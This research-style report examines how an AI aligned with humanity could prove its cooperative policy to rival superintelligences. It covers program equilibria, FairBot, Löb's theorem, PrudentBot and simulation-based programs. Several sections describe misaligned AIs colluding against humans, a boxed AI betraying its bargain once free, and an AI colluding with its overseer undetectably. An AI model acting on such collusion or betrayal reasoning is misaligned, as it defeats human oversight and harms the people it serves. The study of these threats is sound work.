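# Making the decision policy of humanity's AI verifiable to rival superintelligences

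## The claim that rival superintelligences could cooperate with humanity's AI

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every kind of thinking. If several exist with different goals, each will have to decide how to deal with the others. Programs can reach agreement in a way people can't, because one program can read another's source code, predict what it will do, and choose its own action accordingly. Some writers on AI risk expect superintelligences to cooperate this way and humans to have no part in it.

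In *AGI ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that humans cannot join coordination schemes between superintelligences because humans cannot reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. In a world with twenty superintelligences and humanity, he writes, the natural equilibrium is one in which "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". In another entry, he uses this point to argue against the common safety proposal of having one AI check another's work. He imagines an AI that designs nanotechnology and secretly wants staples, and a checker that secretly wants paperclips. Without knowing what the checker wants, the designer can commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. A checker can rely on this commitment only if it can verify it, which a checker of human ability cannot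 do.

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes the steps in more detail. Superintelligences would learn to write down their own values formally, even if those values started as unreadable arrays of numbers. They could then build a successor whose values are a weighted sum of theirs, check its code, and hand it their resources. Humans do not know how to specify their own values, so they cannot tell from an agent's code whether it shares those values. A superintelligence could teach humans the missing technique, but it has little reason to, since adding another party to the deal would shrink everyone else's share. Humans also could not tell whether the technique they were given was correct.

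According to the post, code-reading is plausible but not essential to the conclusion, because strong parties can cut out weak ones just by negotiating faster and in finer detail, as rival colonial powers sometimes did. One commenter objected that the colonial powers mostly fought each other, and that how local peoples fared often depended on which side they joined. The same commenter expected AIs that are partly aligned with humans to form their own coalition, whereas the original argument assumes that none of the negotiating AIs cares about humanity.

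Suppose an AI discovers a weapon that could destroy all its competitors, and binds itself never to use the weapon against anyone who can confirm this promise from its code and has verifiably made the same promise. Another superintelligence may meet both conditions, but humans meet neither, because they cannot confirm the AI's promise from its code and the AI cannot verify theirs.

### Soares's sensitivity condition

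Nate Soares, an AI researcher who shares much of Yudkowsky's outlook, has given the most careful account of what an agent has to learn from reading the other party. He starts from decision theories on which an agent takes into account that others may respond to what it is going to do. He argues that such agents cooperate when cooperation gets them more of what they want, which happens only if the other party's choice depends on theirs. He rejects the inference people sometimes draw, that such agents are friendly to one another.

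The main example is an AI that wants only paperclips, the usual stand-in for a goal with no human value. Humans hold it in a box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. Once free and in control, the AI can consider whether the humans would have kept it locked up if it had been going to betray them. If they released it on a hunch, they would have released it either way, so the AI would give up half the universe and gain nothing by keeping the bargain.

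The condition is that, for a particular AI with fixed code, the partner must decide one way if that code leads to cooperation and the other way if it leads to betrayal. An estimate is not enough. Humans might study the code, put the chance of fair treatment at 50 percent, and reason that an even chance of half the universe (a quarter of it, in expectation) beats whatever the next AI would offer. But the same reasoning would lead them to release every traitor that looks the same to them, and a traitor ends up with twice as many paperclips as an AI that cooperates. Picking aligned AIs out of a large batch somewhat better than chance does not help much either, because the AI in the box cares whether the humans' decision about it depends on whether it would cooperate or betray them.

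An agent that cooperates without checking what the other agent will do can therefore be exploited. Soares compares it to a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it. A clever agent would defect against the rock, unless most of the other agents it expected to meet, weighted by resources, would punish it for doing so. In that case it might cooperate, but Soares doubts that the universe contains many such enforcers.

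The dependence need not be perfect. Soares illustrates this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1 million in one box only if it expects you to leave a second box, containing $1,000, untouched. With those sums, leaving the $1,000 has the higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 50.05 percent of the time. Soares thinks humans facing a superintelligence may still fall short of that accuracy, because the AI can detect their errors by watching them fail to look in the right place. Asking for less does not obviously help. A single star system is roughly a 10⁻²⁴ share of the reachable universe, and Soares guesses that a superintelligence could put the probability that humans were really reading it even lower than that. Some critics accept the argument for large shares but still expect a misaligned AI to spare a millionth or a trillionth of its resources for living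 humans. That expectation does not depend on humans reading the AI's code.

### Why an aligned AI might meet the condition

The proposed way around the exclusion is for an AI aligned with humanity to negotiate and act on humanity's behalf. This report calls such an AI a representative. A rival is a superintelligence with other goals that must decide whether to cooperate with the representative. The proposal assumes that the representative really is aligned and is roughly as able as its rivals.

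These are large assumptions. Soares argues that anyone who could verify a bargain with a misaligned AI could use the same skill to build an aligned one, and so would not need the bargain. This is a strong argument against planning to trade with an AI that humans have not yet released. It is weaker once an aligned AI exists and must coexist with rivals that someone else built.

Given the assumptions, the representative can analyze a rival's code, which humans can't do, and make its own choice depend on the result, so a rival that plans to betray it loses by doing so. Rivals may also be able to read the representative, since it has source code to disclose, unlike humanity as a whole. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, points out that people can only partly tell what others intend, from cues such as a face or a voice, and rely on contracts, treaties and audits to make their promises credible.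 A program can in principle be fully transparent to another program.

Comparable ability also gives rivals a reason to cooperate. The LessWrong post is right that existing signatories gain nothing by admitting a party with nothing to offer. But if humanity's AI commands resources and could do real damage in a conflict, rivals would rather have it inside an agreement. If it were far weaker, a rival could take what it wanted and would have no reason to inspect anyone's code.

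Cooperation between AIs can also be a danger, although research on programs that read each other often treats it as the goal. Levine warns that mutually transparent agents may collude against the humans they work for, in ways that humans can neither match nor detect. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) models such collusion as mutual cooperation, for example between an AI and the AI meant to oversee it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) frames the problem as protecting an agent's principals (the people it acts for) while still obtaining the gains from cooperation. The mathematics is the same whether cooperation is desirable or dangerous, but if humanity's AI is aligned, one party to the deal represents human interests.

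### The prisoner's dilemma

The standard model of the rival's temptation is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the representative and a rival have agreed on a border between the resources each will use. Cooperating means respecting the border, and defecting means raiding across it. Duclaux and colleagues use the payoffs below, with the representative's payoff listed first.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
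|---|---|---|
| Representative cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| Representative defects | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

In the plain game, each player chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. If the rival cooperates, the representative gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the rival defects, the representative gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, and the rival faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 0. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Both players would be better off if they both cooperated, because each would then get 2.

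These payoffs also show how much sensitivity is enough. Let *a* be the probability that your partner cooperates if you are going to cooperate, and *b* the probability that it cooperates if you are going to defect. Cooperating is worth 2*a* − (1 − *a*), or 3*a* − 1. Defecting is worth 3*b*. Cooperation therefore pays when

*a* − *b* > 1/3.

Only the difference between *a* and *b* matters, not the overall level of trust. Against Soares's rock, *a* and *b* are both 1, and you get 2 by cooperating but 3 by defecting. Against a partner that tosses a coin, both are 1/2, and you get 0.5 by cooperating but 1.5 by defecting. Against a partner that predicts your choice correctly five times in six, *a* is 5/6 and *b* is 1/6, so you get 1.5 by cooperating but only 0.5 by defecting. Defection wins the plain game because neither player can respond to what the other does, which makes *a* and *b* equal.

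### The program game

A program game lets the players respond to each other. Each player submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other program's text and outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players receive the payoffs in the table. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) traces the idea to work by McAfee in 1984 and Howard in 1988. Moshe Tennenholtz gave it its modern form in 2004.

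Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, describe this as a higher-level game between the programs' designers, whose only move is to choose which program to send. A program equilibrium is a set of submitted programs from which no player gains by switching to another program alone. For two players, write *U*₁(*p*, *q*) for what the first player receives when the programs are *p* and *q*, and *U*₂(*p*, *q*) for what the second receives. The pair (*p*, *q*) is a program equilibrium if

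*U*₁(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*₁(*p′*, *q*) and *U*₂(*p*, *q*) ≥ *U*₂(*p*, *q′*)

for every alternative program *p′* or *q′*. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, only of the game of choosing programs.

Tennenholtz's example is a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both players submit it, each gets 2. A player who switches to any other program meets defection and gets at most 0, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though each player moves only once. Transparency makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium. If one player submits a program that always defects, the other player can't earn more than 0 with any program.

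Matching source code is a poor basis for a treaty between superintelligences. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that adding one irrelevant comment to the code is enough to destroy the cooperation, and humanity's AI would differ from a rival by far more than a comment. A better design is a conditional commitment, a binding rule of the form "I cooperate if I can verify that you will". The best-known example is FairBot, a program that cooperates exactly when it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. Critch and colleagues observe that a program that would cooperate earns no cooperation in return if its code is too tangled for its partner to analyze.

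### What a rival would have to verify

An AI's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation, whatever its reasons. Its alignment is how well its goals match what the humans it serves want. An AI devoted to human welfare and an AI devoted to paperclips could both follow the policy "respect the border if I can verify that you will", even though only the first is aligned with humanity.

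A cooperative policy on paper gives a rival little to go on. Four things have to be true together:

1. The policy is cooperative, so that it leads to cooperation with a rival that would cooperate in return.
2. The neural network that makes the representative's decisions follows the policy.
3. The program disclosed to the rival is the one that is running.
4. The policy stays in force for as long as the bargain requires.

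Program games directly address only whether the policy is cooperative. The model stipulates that the submitted text is what runs and that it runs once, so the other three requirements are met automatically. Outside the model, each can fail separately. A neural network consists of numerical weights, with no line that states a rule, and Levine notes that even the engineers who design such systems can often follow a system's thinking only through the text it produces while reasoning. A representative could also disclose an honest program and run a different one. Attestation (evidence, usually signed by hardware, of what a machine is running) is meant to solve this problem.

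The policy must also stay in force. The AI in Soares's box makes its promise before its release and has to keep it long afterwards, when nobody can punish it for breaking it. A promise by humanity's representative might have to bind its later versions too. This requirement is awkward for humans, because if they can correct or replace their representative, they can also cancel its promises after a rival has kept its own.

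A rival's doubts about the separate requirements compound. Suppose it is 75 percent sure of each of the four, treats them as independent, and expects the representative to defect no matter what the rival does if any one of them fails. Its confidence that all four hold is 0.75⁴, or about 32 percent. Its expected payoff is then slightly below 0 from cooperating and exactly 0 from defecting, so it defects. If it is 80 percent sure of each, its confidence that all four hold is about 41 percent, and cooperating yields about 0.23 more than defecting.

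## Policies that cooperate when they can prove cooperation

A rival must verify four things, and whether the policy is cooperative is the only one it can settle by mathematical proof, because a policy is a program and people can prove theorems about programs. The representative's designers want a program that cooperates with rivals willing to cooperate in return, never cooperates with a rival that is going to defect, and works even with a rival whose program looks nothing like its own.

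### Programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves

The copy-matching program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so it never loses to a defector, but it also can't cooperate with a rival whose program is written differently. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) bases it on John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that programs can read. The program needs its own text to compare with its opponent's, but it can't simply contain a full copy, because that copy would have to contain another, and so on forever. Instead, it uses a technique called quining, in which it carries a partial description of itself and rebuilds the rest from it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot and notes that McAfee and Howard had already described an equivalent one.

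Even one extra space at the end of a line breaks the match. A computer would run the two programs the same way, but the files differ, so each program defects against the other. Translating one into another programming language has the same effect.

The designers could add a list of other acceptable programs. Barasz and colleagues object that someone would then have to work out in advance which programs belong on the list, when the program was meant to judge that itself. A representative and a rival could also negotiate a common text, but that text would have to be the entire decision procedure on each side.

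### The folk theorem

Copy-matching can still show which outcomes are possible when programs can read each other. A player's security value is the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, this value is 0, because defecting yields at least 0, while cooperating may yield −1.

Tennenholtz proved that a pair of payoffs in a two-player game results from some program equilibrium exactly when the players can reach it by each choosing an action, possibly at random, and each player gets at least its security value. (With more players, the minimum is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player.) Economists call results of this kind folk theorems. *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (Fortnow, 2008) notes that Kalai and colleagues proved a more general folk theorem, which also covers players who coordinate their random choices.

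The proof extends the copy-matching idea. All players submit the same text, which lists the agreed action for each player and a punishment for each possible deviator. If all the texts match, everyone plays the agreed action. If one player's text differs, the others switch to the actions that hold that player's payoff to its minimum, so that player gains nothing by deviating.

The theorem allows many outcomes that are bad for one side. Suppose the agreed text has the representative always respect the border, while the rival respects it with probability 0.4 and raids with probability 0.6. The representative gets 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 on average, and the rival gets 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6. Both are above 0, so this is a program equilibrium. If the representative submits any other program, the rival's program defects, and the representative gets at most 0. Mutual verification can therefore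 sustain a very unfair treaty just as firmly as a fair one. Which treaty the two sides reach depends on bargaining, which the theorem does not cover.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Instead of a matching text, FairBot looks for a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. It cooperates if it finds such a proof and defects otherwise. In its idealized form, it considers every possible proof, however long. Barasz and colleagues use proofs in Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Peano Arithmetic can express what a program does because every program text corresponds to a number, so a claim about the program can be written as a claim about that number.

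FairBot's behavior against simple opponents is easy to work out. It cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, because it can prove that CooperateBot will cooperate. DefectBot always defects, so there is no proof that it cooperates, and FairBot defects.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is harder to see. Each cooperates only after proving that the other will, and neither is instructed to go first, so both searches seem certain to fail. When Critch and colleagues put a version of this puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95 percent predicted defection after a few minutes of discussion.

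The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □*P* for the statement that Peano Arithmetic proves *P*. Since proofs also correspond to numbers, □*P* is itself a statement of arithmetic. Löb's theorem is:

If Peano Arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*, then Peano Arithmetic proves *P*.

The formula □*P* → *P* means that *P* is true if Peano Arithmetic proves it. If Peano Arithmetic is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, it can't prove this formula for some statements *P*. For example, let *P* be the false statement 0 = 1. If Peano Arithmetic proved □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, then by Löb's theorem it would prove 0 = 1. But proving □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is the same as proving that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. So Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

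The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Assume that Peano Arithmetic proves □*P* → *P*.

1. Construct a sentence Ψ that is provably equivalent to □Ψ → *P*. In words, Ψ is "if this sentence is provable, then *P*".
2. Suppose Ψ has a proof. Then □Ψ → *P* has a proof too. So does □Ψ, because Peano Arithmetic can verify any proof that exists. Putting these together gives a proof of *P*. Peano Arithmetic can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □Ψ → □*P*.
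3. By assumption □*P* → *P*, so Peano Arithmetic proves □Ψ → *P*.
4. That is equivalent to Ψ, so Peano Arithmetic has now proved Ψ.
5. Since Ψ has a proof, Peano Arithmetic also proves □Ψ. Together with step 3, this proves *P*.

Let *P* be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes it cooperate if there is a proof of *P*, so anyone who reads the code can prove □*P* → *P*. By Löb's theorem, *P* then has a proof. Both programs find it and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues credit the first proof of this result to Vladimir Slepnev.

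This argument takes advantage of the fact that the two programs are identical, so that one statement describes them both. A representative and a rival would have different programs. Let *A* be "the representative's FairBot cooperates with the rival's FairBot", and let *B* be "the rival's FairBot cooperates with the representative's FairBot". Peano Arithmetic proves each of these lines:

1. □*A* → *B*, and □*B* → *A*. (This follows from the code of the two programs.)
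2. (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*). (This combines the two parts of line 1.)
3. □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*). (A proof of both statements yields a proof of each.)
4. □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*). (This follows from lines 2 and 3.)
5. *A* and *B*. (This is Löb's theorem, applied to line 4.)

The derivation uses only the rule each program follows, so extra spaces, comments and choice of programming language make no difference. The two sides can also use different axioms, as long as both systems include a common core in which the derivation can be carried out.

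A rival can't profit by defecting at the last moment if the program it disclosed is the one that runs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* describes two FairBots on separate computers in separate rooms, which display their answers at the same time. Changing the answer on one screen would not affect the other screen, but a program that displays "defect" at the end is a different program from FairBot. Its opponent would have read that program instead and found no proof that it cooperates, so the opponent would have defected too.

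### Soundness and exploitation

A program is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot is unexploitable as long as its proof system is sound, meaning that everything the system proves is true. FairBot cooperates only when it has found a proof that its opponent cooperates, and if the system is sound, the opponent does cooperate.

A pair of FairBots is therefore a program equilibrium, in which each gets 2. If you switch to another program, you either cooperate and get at most 2, or defect, in which case FairBot also defects and you get 0. In the terms used earlier, FairBot always cooperates if your cooperation is provable and never cooperates if you defect, so *a* − *b* is 1, above the required 1/3.

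Soundness is a stronger requirement than consistency, and a FairBot can be exploited if its proof system is consistent but proves false statements. One such system is Peano Arithmetic with the added false axiom that Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent. By Gödel's theorem, this system contains no contradiction. Barasz and colleagues observe that a FairBot using it still cooperates with an ordinary FairBot. But it also cooperates with an opponent that cooperates only if Peano Arithmetic proves 0 = 1, because the flawed system proves that this opponent will cooperate. The opponent in fact defects. A representative's designers would therefore need to check its axioms as carefully as its code.

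### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues consider it a flaw that FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and gets 2, when it could get 3 by defecting. They give the example of a person with a cold deciding whether to go out and infect others. The virus could mutate into something much worse but doesn't. Formally, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which the virus cooperates, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return. Soares's rock with "cooperate" written on it is the same kind of opponent.

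Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it finds two proofs:

1. a proof in Peano Arithmetic that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot;
2. a proof in a stronger system, PA+1, that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

PA+1 is Peano Arithmetic plus the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. The second check tests whether the opponent's cooperation is conditional. FairBot passes, but CooperateBot fails because it cooperates even with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3.

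The second check needs the stronger system because Peano Arithmetic can't prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects because Peano Arithmetic contains no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so proving that FairBot defects requires proving that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so showing that even one statement has no proof in Peano Arithmetic shows that Peano Arithmetic is consistent, which it can't prove about itself. PA+1 can prove that FairBot defects because DefectBot provably defects, so a proof that it cooperates would yield a contradiction, which the extra axiom rules out.

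If PrudentBot used plain Peano Arithmetic for both checks, it could never prove that another PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots would defect against each other. With PA+1 for the second check, both checks succeed, the first by the same Löbian argument as before. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and it can't be exploited, for the same reason as FairBot.

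An agent needs the test against a third party to cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove this for modal agents, a class of programs whose choices depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent acts toward them and toward certain simpler programs. If a modal agent considers only how the opponent acts toward it, and it cooperates with FairBot, then it also cooperates with CooperateBot, because both opponents provably cooperate with it and it cannot tell them apart.

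A representative that cooperates with every rival would be a CooperateBot, and a rival running PrudentBot would defect against it. Being aligned with humanity does not require unconditional cooperation with rivals, and cooperating with this one would harm the humans whom the representative serves. But no policy is best against every opponent, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against that program and cooperates with all others. The designers therefore have to choose a policy for the rivals they expect to meet.

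### Proof search with a limit

A search through infinitely many proofs never ends if the proof it is looking for doesn't exist, so a real program needs a limit. Bounded FairBot, also known as DUPOC or DupocBot (for "defect unless proof of cooperation"), considers only proofs of at most *k* characters. This limit seems to strengthen the worry about infinite regress, since a proof about a proof about a proof might never fit.

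Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for this case in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Write □ₖ*P* for "*P* has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about the number *k*. In the form that matters here, the theorem is:

If a single proof in the proof system shows that □ₖ*p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*) for all *k*, then *p*(*k*) has a proof that fits within the limit *k* for every *k* above some threshold.

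The proof fits within the limit *k* because its length grows roughly with the logarithm of *k*. A single argument of fixed length covers every large *k*, and applying it to a particular *k* only requires writing that number down, which takes 20 binary digits for one million. The proof is therefore far shorter than *k* once *k* is large enough. Let *p*(*k*) be the statement "bounded FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with itself". FairBot's code makes the theorem's assumption true, so two copies cooperate for large enough *k*.

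The result also applies to two programs with different code and search limits, provided that each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates. Each program must also raise its search limit for opponents with longer code, and both limits must be above some threshold. The theorem shows that a threshold exists but does not give its value. Critch and colleagues list calculating actual proof lengths as an open problem.

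Searching for a proof also takes a lot of computation. The simplest method tries every string of characters in alphabetical order, and the time it takes grows exponentially with the length of the proof. But the theorem holds for any search order. Critch and colleagues point out that if the first string tried happens to be the right proof, both programs finish in a fraction of a second. The representative could therefore find the proof of its own cooperation and send it along with its code, so the rival would only have to check it, which is much easier.

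Superintelligences may not reason in formal proofs, but Critch and colleagues argue that the results need only the abilities to represent numbers and computable functions, derive some beliefs from others, and reason about such derivations and the resources they require. They also describe a probabilistic version, which cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. When two such programs meet, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2*q* − 1, or 90 percent when *q* is 95 percent. Cooperation therefore remains likely despite a small amount of uncertainty about behavior, but each program must still prove the lower bound on its opponent's probability of cooperating.

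### Why the default should be to defect

CupodBot, the counterpart of bounded FairBot, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, so many people expect it to cooperate more easily than bounded FairBot.

For two CupodBots, the opposite happens. Let *p*(*k*) be "CupodBot with limit *k* defects against itself". If there is a short proof of this, CupodBot finds it and defects, so the assumption of the bounded theorem holds again and both programs defect. They cooperate only while *k* is too small for them to analyze each other well enough to find the proof. Critch and colleagues conclude that institutions about to reveal their inner workings should first change their rule from "cooperate unless we expect betrayal" to "cooperate once we know they will".

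A short search limit also hurts the two programs in different ways. With a limit of ten characters, bounded FairBot fails to find the proof that CooperateBot cooperates, so it defects and misses out on mutual cooperation. With the same limit, CupodBot fails to find the proof that DefectBot defects, so it cooperates and gets −1. CupodBot defects against DefectBot only if its limit is long enough for that proof.

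Critch and colleagues conjectured that bounded FairBot would defect against CupodBot and CupodBot would cooperate, but they couldn't prove it. The two programs would have to take opposite actions if they were perfect mirror images, but swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in a program's code does not swap them inside the proof checker that the program uses.

In November 2026, Duclaux and colleagues settled the match by building a proof system in which the symmetry is exact. Earlier work had used an unspecified extension of Peano Arithmetic and assumed that it met certain efficiency conditions. They instead wrote down a specific system. It consists of Peano Arithmetic with two new symbols, one for each action, and an axiom that one of them is 0 and the other is 1, without fixing which is which. The length of a proof is the number of symbols in it. Their argument then takes three steps:

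1. Exchange the two action symbols throughout a proof. The result is still a valid proof, and it has the same length.
2. Exchanging the actions in bounded FairBot yields CupodBot with the same limit. When the two meet, their searches therefore succeed or fail together, and the programs take opposite actions.
3. Either bounded FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects, or the reverse. Bounded FairBot is unexploitable, which rules out the first possibility.

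So bounded FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the shared limit. The table shows each row program's payoff against each column program, using the payoffs above and a large search limit.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | Bounded FairBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bounded FairBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| CupodBot | 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

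Bounded FairBot does at least as well as CupodBot against every opponent in the table. A representative that cooperated unless it found proof of defection would lose to a rival that required proof of cooperation, even though that rival would have cooperated with another program that required the same proof.

### A corrected example and a machine-checked theory

Informal reasoning about these programs is unreliable, even when their inventors do it. Critch and colleagues proposed DIMCID, a program that defects if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's defection. They stated that DIMCID cooperates with CooperateBot.

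Duclaux and colleagues proved that, with a large enough limit, DIMCID defects against everyone. DIMCID looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, then you defect," which formal logic counts as true whenever DIMCID doesn't cooperate. If there is a short proof that DIMCID defects, adding a few symbols turns it into a proof of that statement, which DIMCID finds, and so it defects. "DIMCID defects" therefore satisfies the assumption of the bounded theorem, so it is provable and true whatever the opponent does. A designer who chose this rule as a safeguard would get the same behavior as DefectBot.

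CIMCIC, a similar rule, cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. Critch and colleagues showed that it is unexploitable and that it cooperates with itself and with bounded FairBot.

To guard against such mistakes, Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a programming language in which a small core program, the kernel, checks every step of a proof. The work took around two months and produced about 159,000 lines, including about 11,000 theorems and lemmas. The researchers designed the definitions, statements and overall structure, and AI agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code.

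About 96,000 of the lines prove that the system can verify its own proofs with further proofs of reasonable length. Critch and colleagues had assumed this, with the length of the further proof proportional to that of the original. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16. This bound is enough because the argument applies it only to proofs far shorter than the search limit.

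To trust the results, a reader needs to trust the Lean kernel and the logic library beneath the project and understand ten basic definitions, but doesn't need to trust whoever or whatever wrote the proofs. A rival could likewise accept a proof from a representative it completely distrusts, if it checked the proof with its own software and agreed that the theorem describes the right program.

### Proving that a search failed

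Some matches remain undecided because proving that a search fails can be harder than running it. If a search with a fixed limit fails, the system can prove that it fails, for instance by checking every candidate, but that proof may be much longer than the limit.

Duclaux and colleagues show this with a program they call AntiBot, which searches within its limit for a proof that it defects against itself. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proof system would have proved something false. So the search fails and AntiBot defects. If every failed search had a proof of its failure, and of the resulting action, within the same limit, AntiBot's search would have found the proof that it defects. It didn't, so some failures take proofs longer than the search's limit.

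How much longer depends on how many symbols the system needs to prove that it has no contradiction of length *n* or less. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed that the number is at least *n* raised to some small positive power, but nobody knows whether about *n* symbols are enough.

This affects any match in which one program has to prove that another program's search failed. CupodTrollBot, for example, cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It searches for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot and cooperates if it finds none. It therefore cooperates with bounded FairBot, but bounded FairBot can confirm this only by proving that CupodTrollBot's search failed. If a short enough proof exists, both cooperate. Otherwise, bounded FairBot defects even though CupodTrollBot cooperates.

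Duclaux and colleagues studied 12 programs, which form 78 pairs, counting each program's match with itself. They determined the outcomes of 69 and left nine open. Every open match involves either bounded FairBot or CIMCIC. If the necessary short proofs don't exist, that program defects while its opponent cooperates and gets −1. The program that requires proof therefore risks missing a chance to cooperate, but not being exploited.

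Bounded versions of PrudentBot face the same problem, since they must prove that an opponent such as bounded FairBot finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates. The unbounded version solved this by moving to PA+1, but Duclaux and colleagues observe that a bounded version has no stronger system to move to, only a larger limit. They constructed a bounded PrudentBot, but if it uses the same limit for both checks, whether two copies cooperate depends on the open question about proof length.

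A designer can avoid much of this difficulty by choosing a representative that cooperates because its search succeeded, which a rival can check in a few steps. If the representative cooperates because a search failed, the rival may be unable to confirm that it will cooperate, even when it will. Bounded FairBot is a good choice for this reason, and its cooperation with itself and with CIMCIC is established. PrudentBot gains more from unconditional cooperators but is harder to verify.

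### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to rule out this kind of verification. It implies that no method can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will cooperate. For any program *P*, one can write a new program that runs *P* and then cooperates if *P* finishes. A method that could always tell whether the new program cooperates could also tell whether *P* finishes, and Alan Turing had already proved that no method can do that for every program.

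The theorem is correct, but FairBot doesn't need such a general method. It only needs a proof about the program it is facing, and it defects when it finds none. There will always be programs that cooperate without FairBot being able to prove it. FairBot stays safe by defecting against them, although they miss out on its cooperation.

The theorem applies to all programs taken together, but the representative's designers have to write only one, and they can choose it from a class whose behavior is easy to establish. Tennenholtz's programs contain no loops, so they always finish. For modal agents, which include FairBot and PrudentBot, Barasz and colleagues give an algorithm that quickly works out the result of any match between two of them, although it treats the agents as having unlimited time to search for proofs. A time limit also helps, because you can find out whether a program cooperates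 within a billion steps by running it for that many steps. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) develops programs that run their opponents in this way instead of proving theorems about them.

The rival has to make the same choice about its own program. Critch and colleagues note that bounded FairBot defects against code it can't analyze, which gives every program that meets it a reason to be readable as well as a reason to cooperate. This incentive works only if programs can be readable and still do what they were built to do. FairBot is a few lines long, and a proof about it covers everything it does. If a superintelligence used FairBot's rule, the rest of its machinery would still have to carry out the rule's decision, and a rival's proof would have to cover that machinery too.

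## Policies that cooperate by simulating each other

FairBot needs a proof that covers everything affecting its opponent's choice. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that such a proof may be difficult or impossible to find if the opponent is a large neural network. Running a network is much easier than proving theorems about it. The representative could therefore run the rival's program, name itself as the opponent, and copy what that program does.

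Simulating the other side and copying its action works well if only one side does it. A rival that knows the representative will copy its action gets 2 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates. But if both sides do it, neither program ever produces an answer, because the representative's program starts by running the rival's, which starts by running the representative's, and so on forever. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) uses this loop to show why an agent can't simply predict an opponent that is also predicting it. Two FairBots avoid a similar regress through Löb's theorem, but a simulation can't finish until the simulation inside it finishes.

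A time limit stops two programs from simulating each other forever, but it doesn't make them cooperate. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for up to one second, copies the answer, and defects if it gets none. When two BudgetBots meet, each one's outermost timer runs out first, before the simulation returns an answer, so both defect.

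### Grounded FairBot

Oesterheld fixed the loop by adding an element of chance. His program, grounded FairBot (εGroundedFairBot in the literature), has two steps:

1. With a small probability *e*, cooperate without looking at the opponent.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against grounded FairBot, and copy the result.

When two grounded FairBots meet, each run has probability *e* of being the last in the chain of simulations. The last program cooperates, and each earlier program copies the move it simulated, so both sides always cooperate. The chain contains 1/*e* runs on average, counting the first. If *e* is 0.05, the average is 20 runs, and only about 0.6 percent of chains are longer than 100. The probability of an endless chain is zero. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, allows *e* to be zero for one of the two programs,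 so a program that always simulates and copies its opponent can also cooperate with a grounded FairBot.

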